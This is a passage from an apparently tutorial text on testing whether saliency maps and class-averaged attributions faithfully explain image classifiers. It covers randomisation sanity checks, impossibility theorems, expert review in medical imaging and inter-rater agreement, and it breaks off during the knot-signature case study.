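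### A map shows where, not what

Suppose the class map for lemons is bright over the fruit. The network could be using the yellow colour, the dimpled skin or the pointed outline, since any of these would produce a bright patch in the same place. Two networks could therefore have identical maps while relying on different properties.

Some properties of an image do not correspond to any region of it. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues examined whether skin cancer classifiers use the features that dermatologists use, such as the asymmetry of a lesion, in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*. Of the twelve features they studied, only one, the coloured patches stuck beside some lesions, is a region of the image.

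They measured each feature directly and tested whether it was related to the network's prediction among images with the same diagnosis. By this test, the classifiers used asymmetry and the border for melanoma, but not the colour features that dermatologists consider important. The classifiers also used the patient's age and skin colour. A saliency map could have been bright over the lesion whether or not the classifiers used the lesion's colour.

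This method also produces false positives. The researchers tested four features that should be irrelevant, such as the lesion's orientation in the photograph. By my count of their results, 17 of 276 tests were positive, or 6%, at a threshold that should give 1%. Nine of the 17 involved the image's ID number, which may carry information about where the photograph came from. Semantic features also overlap, so a classifier that uses a lesion's size could appear to use the length of its border.

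Editing one property at a time is a more direct test. We can recolour the lemons, blur their skin or change their outline, and record how the score changes. The Alzheimer's study tested texture this way, using black-and-white brain scans.

### Randomising the network

A map that looks reasonable may depend more on the image than on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a method's maps hardly change, they can't be explaining what the network learned.

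Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Guided Grad-CAM is the method behind the expert and novice maps of amyloid deposits.

In maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had random weights. The absolute values stayed correlated with the originals, but the correlation between the signed maps dropped to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so bright pixels tend to keep large values even when the gradient is meaningless. An average of absolute values can therefore resemble the average input.

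Difference maps are especially vulnerable to this. In the earlier linear example, the two groups' average features differed by (2, 0, 5), and the trained model ignored the third feature. For an untrained model with random weights (1, 1, −1), the difference in gradient × input is (2, 0, −5). Its map highlights the third feature because that feature differs most in the data, and the difference could easily be significant in a permutation test.

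Later work disputed how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when an image contains two objects and only one determines the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the weights changed the maps from every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified.

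Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. First, pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Second, randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers don't respond to a patch of smooth water, no set of weights above them can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map should stay dark there. When they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect, they also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than gradient-based methods. Binder helped introduce LRP, but the argument about lower layers holds for any method.

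The objections are to using the test to rank methods by how much their maps change. A map that stays the same when the whole network is random still fails, and I'd apply this version of the test to a combined map.

The choice of similarity measure also matters. The maps (10, 11, 10) and (11, 10, 11) have a cosine similarity of 0.996, although they rank the features in opposite orders. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map that kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, although only 10.9% of its brightest tenth still matched, about what would be expected by chance.

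These checks still catch problems in current work. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied them to a network that recognises crop diseases. Randomising the final classifier produced Grad-CAM maps with a rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals, and SmoothGrad maps with a correlation of 0.75. The SmoothGrad correlation fell to 0.32 or below only when earlier layers were randomised too. Sarpong and Commey point out that passing is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still be uninformative.

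### Disagreement between methods

Different methods often give different maps for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had run into this in their daily work.

Averaging over more inputs doesn't settle such disagreements. For length in the capped lemon score, more inputs make the average gradient and the average integrated gradient more precise, but don't bring them closer together, because they measure different things. But when two methods are supposed to measure the same thing, a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong.

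*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks so that explanation methods agree more. This makes reports more consistent, but agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, since methods can share a bias. The training also produces a different network, so it can't help explain one already in use.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attribution methods can do no better than guessing at questions such as "Would raising this feature raise the score?" Their main theorem has three conditions:

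- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The features are continuous, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of the input that we are asking about.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

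Under these conditions, every combination of attribution and behaviour near the input occurs in some model. So no rule for inferring the behaviour from the attribution works for all models. In the worst case, such a rule's sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip.

Suppose a score rises from 0 to 2 as a feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 as the feature reaches 1. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives the feature an attribution of +1 when its value is 1. That is the correct change from the baseline, but raising the feature further would lower the score.

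The theorem concerns one input at a time and the worst model in the class, so it doesn't cover averages over inputs or show that ordinary training produces such models. In a separate result that averages over simple models of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

Averaging over inputs doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the feature lies between 0.9 and 1.1 for the whole class, and the score keeps falling at the same rate. Every slope is then negative, but every attribution is positive, and the average attribution is still about +1.

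The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, which answer the question correctly for small enough changes. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) attributes the theorem to very general assumptions, which suggests that knowing more about the model could help.

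Another theorem does cover averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that an average absolute SHAP value of zero does not make a feature safe to ignore. SHAP tests the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, and the results there can cancel the feature's effect on real inputs.

A small example shows how. Suppose a model gives these scores, and the two features are always equal in the data, half the time 0 and half the time 1:

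| | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Feature 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing feature 1 always changes the score by a point, but its SHAP value is zero for every real input. The researchers' own counterexample is stronger because even the scores of real inputs depend on feature 1 in that example.

They also proved that shuffling each column of the data separately, then computing and averaging the SHAP values on the shuffled rows, solves the problem. In the example, the average absolute value becomes 0.25. A small value on shuffled data does justify dropping a feature. This works for tables, but shuffling each pixel position separately across a set of photographs would leave no recognisable object.

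The third result concerns retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across training runs and able to order every pair of features. (They call this last property completeness, but it is unrelated to attributions adding up to the score.)

To prove the theorem, suppose two equally good cameras measure yellowness, and one training run produces a model that relies on the first camera while another produces a model that relies on the second. Any fixed ranking of the cameras is wrong for one of the two models. The theorem requires only that training can produce models with opposite rankings. It covers class-level maps because it applies to overall importance scores, such as an average of absolute attributions.

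Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. Averaging over at least 25 trained models reduced reversals to under 1%, but correlated features then tie. In the camera example, the average map gives the cameras equal importance, although neither model relies on them equally. Neighbouring pixels are often strongly correlated, so the exact order of pixels in a class map means little, but larger regions should be more stable.

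### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A map can be informative and still not alert anyone to a problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added one of three shortcuts to a single class of training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed that each network relied on its shortcut by adding it to images of other classes and requiring more than 85% of the network's predictions to switch to the shortcut's class.

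The maps revealed the tag and the stripes when the test images contained them and the researchers knew what to look for, but they were less useful for the blur. On images without the shortcut, maps from the affected networks were too similar to those from normal networks to give a clear warning. The maps also highlighted a shortcut that the network didn't use. In an accompanying study with 200 people, saliency maps didn't help participants who hadn't been told about possible shortcuts.

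Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information is often in the maps, but people can't see it. For each of three planted artefacts, they trained 100 networks with the artefact and 100 without it. They then trained a classifier to tell from one heatmap whether the network that produced it had been trained with the artefact. On simple images of shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on new networks, compared with 50% for guessing. For images from the affected class that didn't contain the artefact, it was right at least 84% of the time.

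This doesn't solve the original problem, because the classifier learned from networks with a known artefact. But both studies scored heatmaps one image at a time. If each map contains a faint trace in the same place, averaging the maps could make it visible, as counting peaks did for the white square in the cat and car images.

### A sequence of tests

Each of the following tests can show that a combined map is wrong, but none can show on its own that it is right. The test that takes the least work comes first.

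| Test | Result that counts against the map | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | The combined map stays much the same | Whether the map shows the right features |
| Retrain with at least five new seeds | The bright regions move | Whether the method makes the same error every time |
| Plant a known artefact | The map misses it, or highlights it in a network that ignores it | Whether the method finds other kinds of artefact |
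| Delete or insert the highlighted region | The score changes no more than for a control region | Whether the change comes from the content or the mask |
| Retrain on the highlighted features alone | Accuracy is no better than for a control region | Whether the original network used them |

In each test, the combined map should go through the same averaging, scaling and subtraction as the original.

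If retraining moves the bright regions, the original map may still be right about its own network, but it can't support a general statement about the class. In the El Niño study, a network without a weight penalty produced two complementary average maps on different runs with identical settings. Averaging the two maps would have hidden the difference between them.

A planted artefact should resemble the shortcut we are worried about, since a method that finds a tag may miss a blur. We also need to check where the artefact ended up. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) used photographs that AI tools had edited in a marked region. With one tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area was outside that region, so a map that followed the true changes would have scored lower.

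For deletion, we choose the region from one set of inputs and test it on another. Otherwise, pixels that were bright by chance could inflate the test result. Insertion instead restores the region to a blurred image. For a difference map, we track how the gap between the groups changes. In the linear example, setting feature 1 to zero in both groups removes the whole 4-point gap between their average scores.

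Deletion's main weakness is that it creates unnatural inputs. A photograph with a black rectangle is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the rectangle rather than the missing content. Filling the region with a blurred copy is less disruptive, but blur can also affect the network's score. It helps to compare the result with control regions of the same size and to repeat the test with several kinds of filling.

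Kuturin and colleagues show how much random controls matter. They tested 17 kinds of map on a network that detects AI-made images. Deleting the highlighted region beat deleting random regions for 12 of the maps on edited photographs and for 8 on fully generated ones. No version of Grad-CAM beat the random control. Nor did any of the maps on an earlier detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. The researchers caution that failing to beat the control at this sample size doesn't prove a map is uninformative.

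They also used a plain blob in the centre of the image as a control, and it located the edits about as well as their best map. A class average that is bright in the centre, like the one for ships, should also have to outperform such a blob.

If the question is about one specific feature, we can skip the map and query the network directly. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect an effect over 90% of the time without false alarms, as long as the score can't change too abruptly.

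Retraining on the highlighted region avoids unnatural inputs, because the new network learns from masked images. Retraining tests whether the region contains enough information to identify the class, not whether the first network used it. All classes must have the same mask. If lemon images keep the region from the lemon map and lime images keep the region from the lime map, the new network can learn to identify the class from the shape of the mask.

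Deletion and retraining are most informative together. In the suppressor example, removing *x*₂ lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 69%, but a new model trained on *x*₂ alone gets only 50%. A feature with both results helps the network only in combination with other features, so its bright spot on the map doesn't mean that the feature by itself indicates the class.

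## What expert review can confirm

Deletion tests can show that a network depends on a bright region of a combined map, but identifying what the region contains requires a subject expert. Researchers often ask experts whether a map "looks right", but that question combines several others, and a good answer to one doesn't settle the rest.

### Four jobs for an expert

| Job | Question for the expert | What the answer leaves open |
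|---|---|---|
| Naming | What is in this region? | Which property of the region the network uses |
| Judging sense | Would you expect this region to matter for this class? | Whether the map matches the network |
| Spotting artefacts | Could the equipment, the software or the way people collected the data have caused this? | Whether the network relies on the artefact |
| Proposing a hypothesis | If the map is right, what else should be true? | Whether it is true |

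Different features of a map may need different reviewers. An ophthalmologist can recognise the optic disc in an average retinal map, but the technician who runs the camera may be better at explaining a bright corner outside the retina. In the aeroplane example, the researchers who had added the bands of padding were best placed to recognise them.

Studies often ask experts to judge several different things in one review. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three specialists in blood disease rated Grad-CAM maps on five statements. Two concerned the relevance of the highlighted regions, and the other three concerned trust, whether the map gave enough information for a diagnosis, and overall usefulness. A doctor could reasonably trust a prediction more after seeing a map, even without checking anything about the network.

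### Why agreement is weak evidence

An explanation can be faithful, plausible, both or neither:

| | Plausible to an expert | Implausible to an expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The network uses a sign that doctors know, and the map shows it | The network uses a shortcut or an undiscovered sign, and the map shows it |
| **Unfaithful** | The network uses a shortcut, but the map highlights the diseased organ anyway | The map's pattern comes from the attribution method |

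An expert can tell us which column a map belongs in, but not which row.

How much we learn from an expert's approval depends on how often the expert would approve of an unfaithful map. Suppose half of all maps are faithful, and experts approve of 80% of the faithful ones and 60% of the unfaithful ones. An approved map then has a 57% chance of being faithful, up from 50% before the review. If experts approved of only 10% of unfaithful maps, the figure would be 89%. The 60% rate is plausible because hearts and brains are usually near the middle of a scan, and many blurry heatmaps are centered there too.

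Jacovi and Goldberg think a map that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and wrongly believes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. An obviously bad explanation would have made the judge more cautious.

Disagreement between a map and an expert is just as ambiguous as agreement. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, imagine two networks with perfect accuracy, one that relies on the disease and one that relies on a confounder, and two saliency methods, only one of which correctly shows what a network uses. If a map doesn't highlight the disease, the network may be relying on the confounder, the method may be wrong, or both. Their "nightmare scenario" is rejecting a good network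 because of a bad map.

A map can also miss the outlined disease because the outline is incomplete. The object detector used taps to recognise sinks, and the taps were good evidence even though they lay outside the labellers' boxes. In medicine, a map could similarly highlight a real sign of disease that nobody has described yet.

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compared maps with experts' outlines of tumours. Grad-CAM and related methods put between 0.25 and 6.2 times as much of their attribution inside the tumour as expected by chance. The maps passed a randomisation test, changing a great deal when the researchers randomised the deeper layers, but the paper warns against taking them as evidence that the networks base their decisions on tumour tissue.

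### Where geneticists look

Experts can't always explain what they look for, so some researchers record their behaviour instead of their opinions. In *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024) tracked the eyes of 22 genetics clinicians and 22 non-clinicians as they looked at 16 photographs of faces for seven seconds each. Ten photographs each showed a person with a different genetic condition, such as Down syndrome, and six showed unaffected people. Clinicians correctly judged whether the person had a condition 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for non-clinicians.

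The researchers also trained a network to recognise the ten conditions. They made occlusion maps for the correct label by covering one small box of the photograph at a time, then compared each map with the average gaze of the clinicians who had judged that photograph correctly. For a fair comparison, they kept only the brightest part of each occlusion map, so that it covered as much of the face as the gaze map did.

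They used two measures:

- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is the overlap score from Katakam's tests (pixels in both maps divided by pixels in either).
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** treats each map as a probability distribution and calculates Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* and *Q* are the two maps' values at a pixel. The researchers averaged the results for both orders of the maps. It is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit.

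| Comparison | IoU, wider area | IoU, brightest area only | KL, wider area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful clinicians and the network | 0.15 | 0.10 | 11.15 |
| Successful clinicians and successful non-clinicians | 0.47 | 0.34 | 2.73 |

The non-clinicians' gaze was therefore much closer to the clinicians' gaze than the network's maps were. The network's maps still overlapped with the clinicians' gaze more than expected by chance. The wider area covered about 7% of the face, so two randomly placed maps would share about 7% of their area. An IoU of 0.15 means the maps shared about 26%. Random placement is easy to beat, though, because faces have only a few places worth looking at. The KL figures are harder to interpret because KL becomes infinite if one map is zero where the other isn't. For maps that are mostly zero, the result depends on how the software handles the zeros.

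Some of the mismatch may come from how the researchers prepared the maps. Because everyone looks at eyes, noses and mouths, the researchers subtracted each group's average gaze over all the photographs from its gaze maps. The resulting maps show where people looked more than usual, much like comparing one group's saliency map with the whole dataset's. The paper doesn't describe subtracting an average from the network's maps, which would still include any features the network uses on every face.

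Gaze time is also not the same as importance, since Duong and colleagues point out that an expert may recognise a key sign immediately, then spend the remaining seconds searching for subtler ones. The network focused on different areas from the experts, yet in this small test it correctly separated all the affected faces from the unaffected ones and named the exact condition, or the lack of one, for 13 of the 16 photographs. The comparison with saliency maps covered only nine of the ten affected faces, because the network gave the correct condition almost no probability for the other one.

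### Radiologists' outlines

Saporta and colleagues had more images and a better measure of disagreement between experts. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, and comparing the two sets of outlines showed how closely one expert can be expected to match another.

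The researchers tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. They converted each heatmap into an outline and measured its overlap with the reference outline (IoU). They also measured how often the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the reference outline (the hit rate). The hit rate is less strict, because the brightest point can be in the right place even when the two outlines don't match closely.

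Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average its IoU was 26.6% lower than the second group of radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap in IoU was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'. The radiologists' highest average IoU was only 0.720, for enlarged hearts, so an IoU of 1 would be an unrealistic target.

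A network's accuracy did not predict how well its maps matched the outlines. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network had an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.163 and its hit rate was 0.357. Both Grad-CAM scores include only X-rays where the network correctly detected the finding, so missed findings can't explain the low scores.

Resolution may explain part of the gap. Saporta and colleagues note that Grad-CAM's 14 × 14 grid covers an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell spans roughly 143 × 143 pixels. A map that coarse cannot trace a thin tube, however faithful it is. The maps did worst on small findings and on those with complex shapes, as we would expect if resolution were the problem.

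IoU still measures plausibility, because people drew the outlines, even though it looks more objective than an opinion. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using such labels to test faithfulness, and say we should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. When a network mistakes a skin fold for a collapsed lung, a faithful map should highlight the fold.

Radiologists' outlines could also help check class-level maps. If the X-rays are aligned, we can average the outlines for each finding and compare that average with the average saliency map. The map for fluid around the lungs should match the average outline for fluid better than it matches the average outline for an enlarged heart. Without that second comparison, any map that is bright in the middle of the chest could score well. This check would work only for findings that appear in similar places across patients,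 which rules out most lung lesions.

### One specialist and a heatmap

Many medical papers use a much simpler check. Chung, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning-Based Knee MRI Classification for Common Peroneal Nerve Palsy*, trained networks to detect damage to a nerve that runs past the knee, which can leave people unable to lift the front of the foot. The best network had an AUC of 0.946. A neurological specialist reviewed the Grad-CAM analysis, and the paper concludes that the network focused on the nerve. It gives no rating scale and doesn't report how many maps the specialist saw or whether the specialist knew the diagnoses. Agreement between reviewers couldn't be measured because there was only one.

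Expert agreement with a saliency map is weak evidence if the experts could have explained a different map just as easily. In one patient, a shin muscle had visibly wasted away, but the map highlighted the nerve. Chung and colleagues consider this consistent with how the injury develops, since the nerve swells before the muscle changes. But muscle wasting is also a known sign of the injury, so a map that highlighted the muscle could also have been counted as agreement.

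The specialist also had no chance of noticing that the network could have learned to recognise individual knees, which may be a bigger problem. The study had about 16 images per patient, and the researchers divided the images at random into training and test sets, so almost every patient in the test set also had images in the training set. A map centred on the nerve doesn't rule out that the network recognised patients, because the area around the nerve could also help to identify them.

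Comparing maps with published research has a similar weakness. When Jelitzki and colleagues chose networks for their schizophrenia maps, they did not require saliency in particular brain regions, so as not to favour existing findings. They later took agreement with the literature as support for their approach. But the studies they cite link schizophrenia to frontal, temporal and subcortical regions, which together make up much of the brain, so a map could easily overlap with some of them by chance.

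A larger panel helps only if it sees a fair selection of maps. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification*, 21 ophthalmologists rated the clinical plausibility of heatmaps after two reviewers had removed the methods whose maps looked weak or anatomically implausible. That is sensible for choosing a display for doctors, but the ratings don't measure how plausible the original set of methods was, and the removed maps may have been the ones that revealed a shortcut.

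### Have experts rated class-level maps?

In most of these studies, experts rate maps of single images. Even the geneticists' average gaze maps each cover one photograph, because they average across viewers rather than across photographs of the same condition. Controlled studies in which several experts rate class-average heatmaps or difference maps are hard to find, and the closest recent examples use words instead of pictures.

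*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) scores how much named features contribute to a classifier's output for tissue slides, then averages the scores separately for tumour and normal slides. The researchers consulted a pathologist, who judged the model effective because of the features it used, though not perfect. This was a review of a class-level explanation, but by only one person, who knew which class was which.

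In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) split a classifier's output for each tissue slide into contributions from 989 pathology terms and averaged these over the dataset. A language model then turned each class's terms into a short description. To test the descriptions, the researchers compiled reference descriptions of 11 classes from the medical literature, and a pathologist checked them.

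A language model scored each description from 0 to 1. The score combined the share of the description's claims that matched the reference with the share of reference features that the description included. A pathologist separately graded 47 of the descriptions, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87.

| How the terms were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| By similarity to each part of the slide | 0.11 |
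| By the new method, which describes each slide with only a few terms | 0.50 |

The random baseline is the most useful part of the design. Descriptions based on similarity used proper medical vocabulary but were no better on average than random terms. For one type of breast cancer, random terms scored 0.23, which could look like partial success without a baseline.

The score still measures plausibility, because the references describe how each disease looks, not what the classifier uses. If a description omits a known feature, the classifier may ignore it, the method may have missed it, or the slides may not show it. Lazard and colleagues also found that the score depended heavily on the model that links images to words. Three such models had fairly similar classification accuracy, but their descriptions scored 0.50, 0.27 and 0.22.

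### Confirmation bias and trust

People who see an explanation tend to accept the prediction that comes with it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured this in 19 online studies with 950 participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. In some studies, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In others, they saw explanations for four possible classes side by side and had to pick the correct class. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

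These are the results for Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs:

| Task | Network was right | Network was wrong | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map: judged the prediction correct | 72.4% | 67.2% | 50% |
| Four maps: picked the correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% | 25% |
| Four maps: picked the species that the network had chosen | 69.2% | 53.6% | 25% |

With one map, participants accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but no group judged the predictions without maps, so some of it could be a general tendency to say yes. It is clearer that the maps did little to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, since the acceptance rates differed by only 5 percentage points.

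When the network was wrong and participants saw four maps, they picked the bird it had predicted about twice as often as they would have by guessing, even though they couldn't identify the correct bird. This is more encouraging for anyone studying the network, because the maps contained some information about its prediction, though almost none about whether that prediction was correct. Showing maps side by side therefore seems a better way to use human judgement than asking people to approve one map at a time.

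The study left out class-level explanations because it was about accepting or rejecting individual predictions. Reviewers of a class-level map may be even more prone to confirmation bias, since they usually know the class and have a textbook picture of it in mind.

Clinicians sometimes respond to saliency maps with distrust. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists reviewed maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease and complained that the highlights were "very broad and generic". Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust. Their distrust may be justified, but a broad map could also come from a coarse saliency method applied to a good model.

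Other studies measure whether explanations improve decisions. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical models that explain their predictions with similar training examples, found only one such study with clinicians. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound scans, first alone, then with the model's predictions, and then with its explanations too. The explanations raised their confidence but didn't significantly change how much they trusted or relied on the model, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without them.

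In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But the heatmaps always came second, so the radiologists may have improved partly because they had seen the images before. Having them reread half of the images without heatmaps would separate the two effects. Even if the heatmaps caused the improvement, that would only show that they help radiologists, and they could still misrepresent how the model reached its predictions.

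### A protocol for reviewing combined maps

A sound review has to make it possible for the map to fail. These steps do that without requiring much more of the experts' time:

1. Before seeing any maps, each expert marks the regions they expect to matter for each class, and the regions that would surprise them.
2. The researchers mix the real maps with decoys, after putting all of them through the same averaging, scaling and colouring.
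3. The experts see the maps without class names, predictions or accuracy figures, and match each map to a class.
4. At least three experts who didn't build the network rate the same maps separately.
5. The experts answer a separate question for each of the four jobs, with "can't tell" as an option.
6. The researchers report every rating, along with a measure of agreement.
7. Each claim that comes out of the review gets its own test.

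Existing studies include some of these steps. In *A Trustable Spine Abnormalities Classification System Using ResNet50 and VGG16*, an orthopaedic specialist diagnosed the unprocessed images before judging any heatmaps. The blood cell study hid the true label but displayed the network's prediction and confidence, which could easily influence a rating.

An expert's written prediction is more informative when it covers a smaller area. If an expert marks 60% of the brain, a random bright spot has a 60% chance of falling in the marked area. Recording the size of that area lets readers judge how easily a match could occur by chance.

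Decoys measure how often experts approve of a map that can't be right, which is the number missing from the earlier calculation. If experts approve of 80% of the real maps and 60% of the decoys, their approval is very weak evidence that a map is right. Maps from a network with random weights can serve as decoys, but they may look so noisy that experts spot them at once. Smoothed random maps, real maps from another class, and maps from a network trained on shuffled labels are harder to spot. For a difference map, we can reverse the signs, which leaves the same regions bright but assigns each one to the wrong group.

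Most projects have only a few class-level maps, perhaps too few to calculate an approval rate. A line-up works better in that case. We hide the real map among four decoys and ask each expert which one belongs to the class. If three experts guess independently, the chance that they all pick the real map is (1/5)³, or 0.8%. But experts with the same training could all choose the same decoy, or all recognise the real map by an irrelevant difference in texture, so the line-up is worth repeating with new decoys.

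### Measuring agreement between raters

Raters can agree often just because they both approve of nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

where *pₒ* is the share of maps on which two raters agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

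Suppose two radiologists each review 100 maps and judge whether each one is plausible:

| | Lenient pair | Balanced pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 84 | 44 |
| Only the first says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Both say no | 4 | 44 |
| Observed agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% |
| Kappa | 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76 |

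Both pairs agree on 88 maps, but the lenient pair has a much lower kappa because each of its raters approves 90% of the maps. The standard error of that kappa is about 0.18, so even with 100 maps we can barely distinguish it from zero. With six maps, kappa would be almost meaningless. Because kappa depends heavily on how often the raters say yes, it is best to publish the four counts as well.

Kappa can be calculated only when raters have rated the same maps. In the blood cell study, the three specialists each rated a separate set of 50 images, so differences in their ratings could have come from either the specialists or the images. Having all three rate even 30 of the same images would have solved this. Researchers can use Fleiss' kappa for more than two raters. For five-point scales, they can use weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1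 and 5.

A high kappa shows that the raters apply the same standard, which could still be wrong. For example, two radiologists who learned from the same textbook may both reject a correct map because it is unfamiliar.

### Turning remarks into tests

An expert's remark can lead to two kinds of claim, one about the network and one about the world, and these need different tests.

| Remark about a bright region | Test on the network | Test on the world |
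|---|---|---|
| "That part of the brain shrinks in this disease" | Replace it with the same part from healthy scans, and compare the effect with that of other regions | None, if earlier research has already established the sign |
| "That's the edge of the scanner's frame" | Crop or standardise the frame and measure the change in score | Check whether the frame differs between hospitals or groups |
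| "I can't think why that would matter" | Retrain with new seeds, then delete the region if it is still bright | Measure the region in new patients, without knowing their diagnoses |

Regions that experts can't explain deserve as much follow-up as the familiar ones. If researchers test only the familiar regions, they will filter out discoveries along with mistakes.

Lazard and colleagues applied their method to 26 tasks for which the visible signs are mostly unknown, such as predicting a tumour's mutations from its appearance, and produced 34 descriptions. For head and neck cancers caused by HPV, the description included a pattern of small, dark cells and many immune cells, which broadly agrees with two earlier studies of similar models. The description also included more specific features that neither study had established. The researchers treat all of these as hypotheses until someone validates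 them outside the model. They suggest having experts grade the proposed features on slides from new patients, then testing whether the grades are associated with the class.

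## A case that ended in proof: knots and symmetric groups

In medicine, following up an expert's remark about a map usually means another study and another P-value, but in pure mathematics it can lead to a proof. Davies, Veličković and colleagues, a team of DeepMind researchers and mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney, went from two combined maps to proofs in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021).

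They start with a guess that one description of a mathematical object determines another, and train a network to predict the second from the first. If it beats chance on new examples, they use saliency to find which parts of the first description matter, and then look for a formula. For example, we could train a network to predict a polyhedron's number of faces from its vertices, edges, volume and surface area. By Euler's formula, faces = edges − vertices + 2, so a good gradient map for those inputs, in that order, would be (−1, 1, 0, 0).

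### Predicting a knot's signature

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Two loops count as the same knot if we can pull one into the shape of the other without cutting it. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however we pull the loop around. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, measured in a curved geometry called hyperbolic geometry. Mathematicians knew of few links between the two kinds.

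The team trained a small network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of the knots held out for testing, compared with a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2. To see which invariants mattered, they calculated

*rᵢ* = (1/*n*) × Σ |∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*|

where *L* is the training loss and the sum runs over all *n* knots in the data set. This is the absolute version of the class average, with every knot in a single group. The inputs need no alignment, because the third number in the list is the same invariant for every knot.

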